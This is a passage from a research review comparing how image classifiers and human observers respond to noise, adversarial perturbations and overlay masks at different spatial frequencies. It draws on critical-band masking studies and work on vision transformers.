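In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) also used Perlin noise, which film-makers use to imitate natural textures. With a limit of 16 levels, the median Perlin pattern raised the error rate of Inception v3 from 22% to 58%, compared with 49% for the striped patches and 27% for random noise.

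Striped patterns usually spread a network's errors over many classes instead of concentrating them in classes of striped objects. Across all networks, about 90% of the patterns pushed no more than 9% of images into any one class. The most effective pattern led Inception v3 to label 38% of the images it got wrong "window screen," but another pattern with nearly the same error rate had "quilt" as its most common wrong label, at only 6%. Co and colleagues concluded that the patterns excite simple features in the early layers, which many classes share. They inferred this from the patterns' resemblance to the filters in those layers and from the spread of errors, and did not measure the activations.

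The most harmful frequency also depended on the pattern. Errors were more common with wider stripes in the striped patches, while for Perlin noise they were more common with finer bands, except in an adversarially trained network.

### Optimised perturbations follow the model's own sensitivity

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that the frequencies in optimised perturbations depend on the dataset. It rejects the long-held assumption that these perturbations consist mainly of high frequencies, which researchers made partly because people barely notice them. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. These perturbations looked high-frequency only by comparison with photographs, which have most of their strength at low frequencies.

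Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured the sensitivity directly. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and applied the Fourier transform to it. They proved that this gives the gradient with respect to the strength of each wave. The sensitivity at frequency k is the share of the gradient's total power there:

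Pₖ = (power of all waves with frequency k, in any direction) / (power of all waves except the constant)

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was most sensitive to middle frequencies, one trained on CIFAR-10 to high frequencies, and one trained on photographs of house numbers to low frequencies. The spectra of PGD perturbations closely matched these sensitivity profiles.

Some of this match is expected, because PGD follows the gradient. Krishnamachari and colleagues got better evidence by training new networks with a penalty on gradient power outside a chosen frequency band. Networks trained to be sensitive to middle frequencies made the most errors when the researchers added middle-frequency waves, and PGD perturbations against them also moved to that band. A network's sensitivity profile can therefore predict both which periodic noise will harm it and what an optimised perturbation against it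 will look like.

### Why small filters let in high frequencies

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) suggest why many convolutional networks are sensitive to high frequencies in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. A narrow filter cannot respond to only a narrow band of frequencies. The filter [−1, 2, −1], for example, responds to every frequency on the 8-pixel row except zero, and a filter that responded to just one would have to be as wide as the row.

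In one experiment, researchers hid a faint pattern in CIFAR-10 images that revealed the class but contained only high frequencies. A network with three layers of small convolutions learned to use the pattern and reached 98% accuracy. Fully connected networks and networks with filters as wide as the image stayed at about 41%. A network with small filters but separate weights at each position reached 55%. To use the pattern well, a network needed small filters and had to apply the same ones at every position, as a convolution does.

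The images matter too. On handwritten digits, which contain no useful high-frequency information, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the types of network. This agrees with the example of [1, 2, 1], which is narrow but responds mainly to low frequencies. Small filters allow a network to rely on fine detail, and training encourages this when fine detail predicts the class.

### The patch grid of a vision transformer

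A vision transformer also begins with a convolution. It cuts the image into 16-pixel patches and multiplies each by the same matrix, which amounts to a convolution with 16-by-16 filters and a stride of 16. On a 224-pixel image, frequencies that differ by a multiple of 14 cycles therefore produce the same variation across the 14-by-14 grid of patches. A vertical grating with 14 or 28 cycles looks identical in every patch, so it adds the same vector to each patch's embedding.

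This doesn't necessarily destroy information. In the 8-pixel example, a second filter that kept the even-numbered pixels would distinguish the two waves. A patch embedding has hundreds of filters, which in the standard design is enough to preserve all 768 numbers in a patch.

*ResVision* (2026) measures this in an image-text model that merges four patches into one vector for each region of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers trained linear decoders to reconstruct the region from the model's activations. Right after the patch embedding, the decoders could recover patterns as fine as the pixels can show, 16 cycles per region. After the full encoder, they explained less than half of the variation in anything finer than 0.77 cycles per region, or about one cycle every 42 pixels. So in this model, the later layers lose far more detail than the strided embedding does. The test covers only what a linear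 decoder can read from a single vector, so a fine wave it cannot reconstruct might still change the model's answer.

The patch grid can cause errors of its own. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) reports that image-text models count the cells of a coloured grid less accurately at regularly spaced cell sizes, when the cell borders line up with the patch borders. The grid in that task is the subject of the picture and not a perturbation, but the result shows that the exact spacing of a periodic pattern can matter. To prevent aliasing in the embedding, the model in *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) computes the filters at every pixel and removes the high frequencies before it shrinks the result.

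Tsuzuku and Sato's proof does not extend to the rest of a transformer. Self-attention combines patches with weights that depend on the image, so it is not a fixed convolution and can mix frequencies.

The embedding does affect the frequencies of an optimised perturbation. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained small transformers on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels. PGD perturbations against all of them were more concentrated at low frequencies than those against a ResNet-18, and larger patches lowered the frequencies further. When the researchers gave each patch position its own embedding matrix, so that the embedding was no longer a convolution, the frequencies fell again. PGD still succeeded against at least 99.7% of images for every transformer, including those without a convolutional embedding.

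### Why measurements of transformers disagree

Heat maps of larger transformers give conflicting results. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), the large transformer ViT-L/16 withstood most single waves, while a ResNet-50 failed at high frequencies. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), the smaller ViT-B was highly sensitive to high frequencies.

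Training data may explain the conflict better than architecture. The ViT-L/16 and BiT, a convolutional network in the same comparison, were each trained on a larger dataset before ImageNet, and both withstood the waves. The training schedule also matters. *FastDINOv2* (2025) presents a version of the transformer DINOv2 that learns coarse image content first. Its errors fell sharply for waves of low to middle frequency but rose for some of middle to high frequency.

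Studies of optimised perturbations also give conflicting results. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the high frequencies from perturbed CIFAR-10 images and restored them step by step. The accuracy of convolutional networks first rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as middle and high frequencies returned. Three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, already lost accuracy at low and middle frequencies. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) similarly found that transformers resist high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks, and that adding convolutional blocks weakens this resistance. But Krishnamachari and colleagues found an ImageNet transformer sensitive to middle and high frequencies. And in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial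 Attacks* (2021), the perturbations against a ResNet were centred on low frequencies, while those against transformers covered the whole spectrum.

Image size may account for part of this. ViT-B/16 normally takes images 224 pixels wide, and CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. If Chen and colleagues enlarged them to 224 pixels, nearly all the original detail would lie in the lowest seventh of the frequency range, and "low" would not mean the same thing as it does on ImageNet.

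The studies also measure different things. The spectrum of a finished perturbation shows which frequencies are strongest in it, but those frequencies may contribute little to the error. Filtering an image tests the contribution more directly, but *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* points out that removing the low frequencies also removes much of the information needed for the correct label. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test on a ResNet-18 by swapping frequency bands between the clean and the perturbed image. Accuracy fell gradually as they took more of the high frequencies from the perturbed image.

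In a transformer, "high frequency" can also refer to either rapid variation between pixels in the image or rapid variation between patches in the feature map. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) cites evidence that transformer blocks weaken high frequencies in the feature map, while convolutional networks amplify them. A fine grating with 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image is the same in every patch, so its frequency in the feature map is zero, and a block that smooths out differences between patches would leave it intact.

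Recent encoders retain fine detail. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed all frequencies below 32 cycles per image and trained a simple classifier on the encoders' outputs, using 16 examples per class. Averaged over 11 datasets, DINOv3 reached 56% accuracy, DINOv2 50%, SigLIP 45% and CLIP 37%. SigLIP and CLIP learned from images paired with text, and the two DINO models from images alone.

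*HAFI-VLM* (2026) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 also differ in how the frequencies in their feature maps change from layer to layer, and that each encoder's pattern of change stays almost the same across six very different benchmarks. Both encoders were ViT-L/14 models with the same patch size and basic design, so the difference probably comes mostly from training.

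## Do people and networks rely on different spatial frequencies?

The mathematics of convolution shows which waves a network amplifies. To learn whether the same waves impair people's recognition, researchers add noise limited to a narrow range of frequencies and measure how much of it people and networks can tolerate. Noise harms people's recognition mainly within a range 1 to 1.5 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). For most networks, the harmful range is at least twice as wide. This difference helps predict which noise will mislead a network but not a person, though it explains much less about optimised perturbations.

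### Masking letters with noise

Harvey Fletcher developed this method, called critical-band masking, in 1940 to study hearing. If an observer uses only certain frequencies for a task, only noise at those frequencies will hurt performance. The band in which noise hurts performance is the observer's channel.

Solomon and Pelli (1994) applied the method to reading in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*. They found that people identify letters of a given size through a single channel about one octave wide, the same one they use to detect gratings. This is surprising because every frequency band contains information that distinguishes one letter from another, as Oruc and Landy point out in *Letter identification*.

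Solomon and Pelli compared people with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image. Young and Smithson (2014) explain in *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions* that the ideal observer used the low frequencies and people did not, so the lower edge of the human channel must come from the visual system and not from the letters.

Young and Smithson also describe experiments by Najib Majaj and colleagues from 2002, which related the channel's position to the number of strokes in a letter. With both frequencies measured per degree of visual angle, the rule is

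channel frequency / 10 = (stroke frequency / 10)^(2/3)

For letters one degree wide with 1.57 strokes per degree, people use a channel at 2.9 cycles per degree. Doubling the size of the letters halves the strokes per degree but lowers the channel frequency by only 37%. People therefore use slightly finer detail, relative to letter size, in large letters than in small ones.

Majaj and colleagues found that people kept using the same frequency band when noise covered it, even though other frequencies were clean. When the researchers filtered the letters instead, the channel moved towards the frequencies that remained. So a channel measured with noise shows which frequencies people use by default, but they can recognize things by other frequencies when they have to.

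Chung, Levi and colleagues (2002), in *Spatial frequency properties of letter identification in amblyopia*, describe a rival account that does not require a special channel. People are more sensitive to contrast at some frequencies than at others, and letters also differ from one another more at some frequencies. Together these could produce the same tuning. Comparing which noise harms people and which harms networks does not require settling this dispute about the mechanism in people.

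### Fourteen people and 76 networks

Photographs contain objects and details of many sizes, so people might need a wider band to recognise them. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* with 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They converted the images to greyscale, because the noise is hard to define for colour, and cut the contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels past black or white.

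The noise came in seven bands, each an octave wide, labelled 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band was tested at four strengths, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. These combinations and a noise-free condition made 29 conditions, each with a little over 30 images. Fourteen people did the task online with no time limit. The 76 networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and adversarially trained models.

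For each band, Subramanian and colleagues found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They turned it into a sensitivity score: 4 for a strength of 0.02, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08, 1 for 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. Then they fitted a bell curve to the seven scores:

score(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the number of octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, A is the height of the peak, μ is its position and σ is its spread. The channel's centre is 1.75 · 2^μ cycles per image. Its width is the curve's full width at half its peak height, 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ.

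| | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Height A | 4.00 | 3.51 |
| Position μ | 4.50 | 4.49 |
| Spread σ | 0.42 | 1.69 |
| Centre (cycles per image) | 39.6 | 39.3 |
| Width (octaves) | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The human and ResNet-50 channels have almost the same centre, but ResNet-50's is wider. It runs from about 10 cycles per image up to the finest detail a 224-pixel image can hold, while the human channel runs from 28 to 56. Across all 76 networks, Subramanian and colleagues report channel widths from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves.

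For noise at 14 cycles per image, an octave below the human channel, x is 3. The curve for people gives a score of 0.007, so even the strongest noise should leave their accuracy above 50%. The curve for ResNet-50 gives 2.4, which corresponds to a noise strength of 0.06, or about 16 of the 255 brightness levels. Noise in this band with a standard deviation of 20 levels should therefore make ResNet-50 wrong more often than right but barely affect people.

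### How narrow is the human channel?

The width may not be exactly one octave. The fitted human curve has a height of only about 2 at 28 and 56 cycles per image, the two tested bands nearest the centre. It peaks at 4 between those bands, where Subramanian and colleagues tested no noise. A curve through the same two points with a peak of 3 would be 1.3 octaves wide. When the researchers fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves.

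In later work from the same laboratory, the channel is mostly 1.5 octaves wide. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, showed seven people noisy photographs for 200 milliseconds each and found a width of about 1.5 octaves, so the narrow band does not depend on unlimited viewing time. When the size of the photographs changed, the channel's centre followed the same two-thirds rule as for letters. People's channel in cycles per image therefore depends on how large the picture appears, which an online experiment cannot fully control.

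The channel's width also depends on the content of the picture. In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition* (2024), Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli removed the backgrounds from ImageNet photographs, and the median width rose from 1 octave to about 1.5. They had predicted this from the hypothesis that people partly use frequency to separate an object from its surroundings. If so, the channel is not a fixed filter applied before recognition.

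Even at 1.5 octaves, the human channel is narrower than that of any network in the 2023 study. But part of the gap comes from the scoring, because higher noise tolerance in every band can by itself make the measured channel narrower. Suppose a network scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 across the seven bands. Its channel, measured at half the peak height, is four octaves wide. A second network tolerates four times as much noise in every band, so each of its scores is 2 lower, with a minimum of 0. Its scores are 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and its channel is two octaves wide.

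According to the fitted curves, people tolerate about 2.6 times as much noise as ResNet-50 in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image. If ResNet-50 tolerated about 2.6 times as much noise in every band, its width would fall from 4 octaves to just under 3. That is still well above the human figure, so people seem more selective, but by less than the original widths suggest.

Brain measurements also show that tolerance to noise can change while the channel's width stays about the same. Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while ten people viewed similar noisy photographs. They trained a classifier to identify the photograph each person was seeing from this activity. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, noise disrupted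 the decoding over a range of about two octaves of spatial frequency. The range was about the same in the later areas that handle objects, but halving the decoding accuracy took eight times as much noise power there as in V1. These results suggest that early vision sets the width of the channel and later stages make recognition within it more tolerant to noise.

The same measurements put the channel's centre at 19 cycles per image, about an octave below the 2023 estimate. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers label their bands. An image 224 pixels wide can show at most 112 cycles across, so an octave-wide band cannot be centred at 112.

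### Adversarial training and low-contrast images

If a wide channel makes networks fragile, robust networks should have narrow ones. Subramanian and colleagues' 2023 results only partly agree. Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels resisted PGD better. In a series of ResNet-50 networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training, the channel widened as robustness rose. Width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in these networks' accuracy under attack. (The same three properties explained 51% of the variation in shape bias across all networks.)

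That PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 25 brightness levels. At the more usual limit of 4 levels (4/255), the relationship between width and robustness disappeared among the adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the attack being so weak that even lightly trained networks could resist it.

The test images are a more serious problem because they were grey and low in contrast, while most of the networks had learned from colourful photographs at normal contrast. Of 88 candidate networks, 12 scored below 50% on these images before the researchers added any noise, including the three ResNet-50 networks with the most adversarial training. The remaining networks lost little accuracy from the change in colour and contrast, so low contrast is unlikely to explain why ordinary networks have wide channels.

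It could explain why adversarial training seems to widen them. A network that starts at 90% accuracy has to lose 40 percentage points to reach the threshold, while one that starts at 60% has to lose only 10. Weak noise in almost any band can cause a 10-point drop, so the second network appears sensitive to almost every band.

The published numbers also show no clear trend. Subramanian and colleagues name one of the three excluded networks as having the widest channel. For the more lightly trained networks, the fitted curves give channel widths of 4.5 octaves without adversarial training, 3.9 with a little, and 6.4 with more, so the channel does not widen steadily.

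*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) repeated the test on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. It divided each network's accuracy under noise by its accuracy on the same low-contrast images without noise. It also used the whole ImageNet validation set and all 1,000 classes. The result reversed. Adversarially trained networks clustered among those with the narrowest channels, and networks with narrower channels tended to be more accurate under PGD attacks.

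Gavrikov and Keuper changed several things at once, so the division alone may not explain the reversal. Subramanian and colleagues tried a similar correction on some of their networks and found channels much like the original ones. Still, the claim that adversarial training widens the channel now depends on the measurement that is less able to handle low starting accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper found no correlation between the channel's centre and any of their benchmarks. Across all 48 networks, neither the channel nor a preference for low or high frequencies predicted performance on every kind of test. Networks that performed better on low-frequency images resisted PGD better, but low-frequency performance was a poor predictor of accuracy on ordinary photographs or under other kinds of damage.

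### Larger models come closer to people

The 2023 study tested mostly models of moderate size. Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (*VFA*, 2024) ran the same procedure on more than 1,200 models, including versions of CLIP. Larger models tended to have narrower channels. If the trend continued, a model with about 31 billion parameters would match the one-octave channel width of people.

Training made a large difference between models of the same design:

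| Model | Width (octaves) |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.9 |
| The same, trained further on ImageNet's 1,000 classes | 3.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 3.5 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16, 1,000 classes | 2.1 |
| BEiT-V2 ViT-L/16, about 22,000 classes | 0.8 |

The last model has a narrower channel than people do, so artificial networks don't always have wide channels. Its width alone does not show that it selects frequencies as people do, because a model that tolerates more noise in every band also gets a narrower fitted curve, and Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues did not correct for this. A model with a narrow channel can also do poorly under other kinds of damage, as BEiT-v2 models did on the opaque shapes in *LAION-C*.

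Networks' wide bands do not appear to come from using more of the useful information in a picture. *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* (Peiris, Patel and Murray, 2026) compared 18 networks with five ideal observers. The networks' channels were about two octaves wide on average. The ideal observers relied most on the lowest frequencies and progressively less on higher ones. The networks therefore missed informative low frequencies, as people do with letters.

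In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian and colleagues suggest that recent foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data, may achieve human-like tolerance to noise in a different way from the brain. Training on image-text pairs or optimised perturbations pushes a model to represent a noisy picture and its clean version identically, whereas the later areas of the human brain still respond to the noise, though far more weakly than V1 does. The study did not test any such models, so this remains a hypothesis.

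Multimodal models also differ from people in which faint patterns they can detect. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compares them with people, who see faint gratings best at about 4 to 6 cycles per degree of visual angle. Some models had a similar peak at middle frequencies, while others had sensitivity curves that were flat, only rose, or only fell. Most were less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. Contrast sensitivity measures whether a model can detect a pattern, which is a different ability from recognizing an object through noise.

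*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that networks behave more like people when the images contain only low frequencies, or only a range of frequencies matched to human vision. The frequencies a network uses therefore have some effect on how human-like its answers are. Researchers have also directly tested whether those frequencies determine how well the network withstands an optimised perturbation.

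### Networks trained to match the brain

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) started with seven networks that earlier work had made more robust through neural guidance. Each network was trained both to classify photographs and to make its second-to-last layer resemble the activity that photographs evoke in one area of the human visual cortex. The seven areas ranged from V1 to the temporal-occipital area, which lies much later in the visual pathway. Networks guided by later areas were more robust. Networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses to the wrong photographs, did not gain robustness in this way.

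To see which frequencies each network relied on, Shao and colleagues computed PGD perturbations at a limit of 4/255, kept the successful ones and measured how their power was spread over the octaves. They then compared each octave's share of the power with the gain in robustness across the seven guided networks and three controls. The table shows Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

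| Octave (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness gain (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The more robust the network, the larger the share of the perturbation's power that fell in the human channel, with almost no exceptions. This is weaker support for the frequency account than it appears, because the comparison covers only ten networks and the shares have to add up to 100%. A network that loses sensitivity to the finest detail must therefore show a larger share at other frequencies.

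### Training on the human band does not help

Shao and colleagues therefore trained networks to rely on particular frequencies and tested whether this made them more robust. They used phase scrambling, which keeps the strength of every wave in a photograph but shifts the crests at random. Scrambled frequencies carry almost no information about shapes, so a network has to use the ones left intact. They scrambled everything outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, and trained five ResNet-18 networks from scratch for each setting, on 50 ImageNet classes. They measured robustness as accuracy under PGD at seven limits, from 1/255 to 7/255.

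Networks trained with scrambled images that kept only the human channel intact were less robust than ordinarily trained networks, and using more of these images reduced robustness further. The training still worked as intended, since perturbations against these networks had more of their power in the target band. Keeping only low frequencies left robustness unchanged or improved it slightly. Training on a mix of scrambled images, some keeping the human channel and others keeping the frequencies below 3.5 cycles, also reduced robustness, although it produced frequency shifts closer to those of the guided networks.

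The exact band that the human-channel training preserved is in some doubt. The printed formula centres the filter at 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image. In the 2023 study, 4.5 is the number of octaves above 1.75, which puts the centre at 39.6. The missing factor of 1.75 may be only a notation error, because the measured shift was in the intended band. If the training code also omitted it, the filter was close to the 2026 brain-imaging estimate of 19 cycles. Either way, the training favoured a band that researchers have identified as the human one.

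Low frequencies bring a small benefit, so they might explain part of the effect of neural guidance. Shao and colleagues compared effect sizes in more networks, trained in the same way as the guided ones. Networks trained to favour frequencies below 3.5 cycles shifted about twice as far towards low frequencies as the guided networks had, but were no more robust than any of them. Networks trained with a mixture of low-frequency filters shifted up to four times as far, but were only as robust as the network guided by the lateral occipital area, which had hardly shifted. If low frequencies were the main source of robustness, these larger shifts should have brought larger gains.

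The opposite test gave a similar result. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the human channel during training, robustness fell, but it fell further when they scrambled only the lowest frequencies. Information in the human channel may help a little, but it is not uniquely necessary.

Frequency training also did little to make the networks' internal representations more like the brain's. Shao and colleagues took 1,000 photographs and compared which pairs a network represents as similar with which pairs evoke similar activity in a person's visual cortex. Most of the frequency-trained networks matched the brain about as well as ordinary networks did, and far less well than the guided networks. Shao and colleagues conclude that the guided networks' use of frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. They suggest that robustness comes from how a network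 arranges object categories relative to one another, but these experiments did not manipulate that arrangement.

The experiments covered only one small convolutional architecture. They also changed frequency use through the training images, whereas the human channel may depend on how the visual system is built. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work that improved robustness by placing a fixed low-pass filter in front of the network. Such a filter also changes the gradients that PGD uses, so part of that gain may come from making the attack less effective.

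### Which failures frequency can explain

Optimised perturbations are also weak, which is another reason to doubt that the human channel protects people from them. At a limit of 4/255, a perturbation has a standard deviation of at most 0.016, while the weakest noise in Subramanian and colleagues' 2023 test had one of 0.02. ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 50% only at about 0.028, even in its most sensitive band. People's accuracy fell that far only at several times 0.016 in both of the bands tested where they were most sensitive. These thresholds come from pictures with a fifth of their normal contrast, which should make noise more harmful. Ordinary noise as weak as an optimised perturbation would therefore do limited damage to either people or the network, whatever its frequency. PGD does more harm because it follows the network's gradient. A narrow channel would not be needed to explain why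 people withstand changes this small.

Shao and colleagues' results are evidence against frequency use as the main cause of robustness to optimised perturbations, but they do not affect the finding that noise outside the human channel harms most networks more than it harms people. Critical-band masking measures that harm directly. Shao and colleagues did not run it on their guided or frequency-trained networks, so those networks might tolerate band-limited noise much as people do, or no better than an ordinary ResNet-18.

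The finding probably extends to some periodic noise. Yin and colleagues' ResNet-50 made many errors under single waves with up to 31 cycles in each direction, and most of those waves lie below the range of 28 to 56 cycles. A wave with 10 cycles across the image, for example, is about 1.5 octaves below that range, so people should recognize the picture easily. This prediction comes from experiments with noise in which many waves overlap at random, and a single regular grating may affect people differently.

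Overlay masks are harder to explain this way. Zimmerli and colleagues showed people pictures covered by a seven-by-seven grid of hexagons. The grid repeats about seven times across the picture, well below the human channel, but its sharp edges add waves at 28, 35, 42, 49 and 56 cycles per picture, which fall inside the channel. People still named most of the pictures correctly when the mask was at half opacity, so they must have used something other than frequency to separate the mask from the object.

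## Why can people see through an overlay that misleads a model?

People can probably see through a mask such as Zimmerli and colleagues' hexagon grid because they see it as a separate layer in front of the object, while an ordinary classifier treats mask and object as one picture. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments with opaque objects that hide what is behind them. A standard ResNet50 came close to human accuracy after training on overlays, but it did worse when the mask's colours changed, so it may have learned a narrower skill than people have.

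### Four effects in one overlay

An overlay changes a picture in four ways, and each could cause errors. No study seems to have isolated all four with the same mask, but some tests come close.

| What the overlay does | Control that would isolate it | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hides parts of the object | Random holes with soft edges | Blacked-out patches, usually with hard edges |
| Lowers the contrast of the rest | A plain veil of one colour | Random changes to the contrast of whole photographs |
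| Adds edges and textures | The same pattern around the object instead of over it | Objects cut out and pasted onto noise |
| Adds energy at the frequency at which it repeats | A scrambled pattern with the same strength at every frequency | No direct test |

Lower contrast alone does little harm. In one test, Zimmerli and colleagues multiplied all the pixel values in a photograph by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. A factor of 0.5 has the same effect as a plain black overlay at half opacity. The table below compares this test with four masks at opacity 128, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It shows the attack success rate, the share of a model's correct answers that the change turned into errors.

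| Attack success rate (%) | ResNet50 | ViT-L/16 | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random contrast | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Triangles, 4 per row | 92.2 | 33.0 | 12.6 |
| Triangles, 7 per row | 99.1 | 52.8 | 22.9 |
| Hexagons, 4 per row | 99.0 | 66.6 | 28.2 |
| Hexagons, 7 per row | 99.6 | 89.2 | 60.2 |

Only about 22% of the random factors are 0.5 or lower. Even if all of ResNet50's errors came from photographs with these factors, it would have failed on about 13% of them, compared with more than 90% under any of the masks. Low contrast may still make the other effects worse, because the object is then fainter relative to the mask's edges.

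The masks in the table have the same opacity, so the differences between them must come from the pattern. Using seven shapes per row instead of four makes the mask repeat more often but also adds edges, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects. A denser grid is not always more harmful, since one BEiT-v2 model failed on 78% of images with four hexagons per row and 69% with seven. A pattern also need not repeat regularly to cause errors. Co and colleagues' randomly scattered striped patches changed many labels too.

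Zimmerli and colleagues also tested texture that did not cover the object. They cut objects out of 2,055 photographs and pasted them, at the same size and position, onto a black background or onto Perlin noise. The attack success rate rose from 10% on black to 61% on noise for the same BEiT-v2 model, from 9% to 42% for a Swin transformer, and only from 18% to 22% for ResNet50. Texture beside an object is enough to mislead some models, but ResNet50's errors under overlays probably depend on the pattern crossing the object.

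### Black patches are also false evidence

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and blacked out some at random. With half the patches black, ResNet50's accuracy was 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, reached 70%. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the picture missing.

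Missing information cannot fully explain why a ResNet-50 fails on partly covered images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that as they blacked out more patches of an image, the network increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. When they retrained the network on images with half the patches missing, it kept its original predictions much more often. Retraining did not restore the missing parts, so many of the earlier errors must have come from how the network processed the black squares, or from its lack of training on isolated parts of images.

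Jain and colleagues avoided this problem in a transformer by deleting the vectors of the missing patches, so the model received no black squares. This would not work for most overlays. For example, a mask with seven shapes per row repeats every 32 pixels on a 224-pixel image, so it touches nearly every 16-pixel patch.

The advantage of transformers may also come partly from their training. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) point out that modern models often learn from images made with CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, or Mixup, which averages two photographs to make a kind of half-transparent overlay.

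Kassaw and colleagues also compared models with 20 people on photographs in which real things partly hid the object. Transformers were only modestly less accurate than people. But fences and leaves, which leave the object visible through many small gaps, reduced the accuracy of models, especially convolutional networks, much more than that of people. Fences and leaves are probably the closest natural equivalent of an overlay mask, although they are opaque.

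### How a viewer could separate the layers

A half-transparent shape leaves a clue where an object's own edges pass beneath it. Suppose two neighbouring parts of the object have brightness x and y outside the shape, and p and q where they continue under it. The overlay blends the same colour into both, so that colour cancels when we subtract:

p − q = (1 − a)(x − y), which gives a = 1 − (p − q)/(x − y)

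In the earlier example, brightness values of 100 and 180 became 178 and 218 under a white mask. The difference fell from 80 to 40, so the opacity a is 0.5. The mask's brightness is then (178 − 0.5 · 100)/0.5 = 256, which is white apart from rounding. Once the viewer knows the mask's opacity and brightness, the blending formula gives the original brightness of everything under it. The method works for any mask colour, as long as the mask is not completely opaque.

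People can see a transparent layer without doing this arithmetic. They tend to see one when contrast drops at a border but the object's contours continue across it. Zimmerli and colleagues recorded only which class people chose, so their experiment does not show whether people recognized the objects this way.

The viewer also has to work out which edges belong to the object and which to the thing in front of it. Most classifiers have no specific mechanism for this. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* used soft-edged blobs to hide parts of objects, since its model could not tell whether an edge belonged to the object or to whatever covered it. Such blobs are a good control for overlays because they remove information while adding few new edges.

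People often perceive an object as continuing behind an opaque occluder, which vision scientists call amodal completion. The brain may represent some of the hidden contour. Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, cite a brain-imaging study in which the early visual areas V1 and V2 represented the covered part of a simple shape at its proper location. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, found that people recognized objects better when a visible black surface covered parts of them than when parts were simply missing.

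People recognize a partly covered object more easily when they know what is covering it. Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, showed people one object, then a picture in which one object partly covered another, and asked them to name the covered one. People who had just seen the covering object by itself were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% after seeing an unrelated object, and answered about 40 milliseconds faster. The benefit was small but appeared at low, medium and high levels of occlusion. Kang and colleagues call this explaining away, meaning that once a viewer has identified the occluder, the strange features it causes need no other explanation. Only 41 of the 182 online participants passed the quality checks.

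### Hidden objects take longer to recognize

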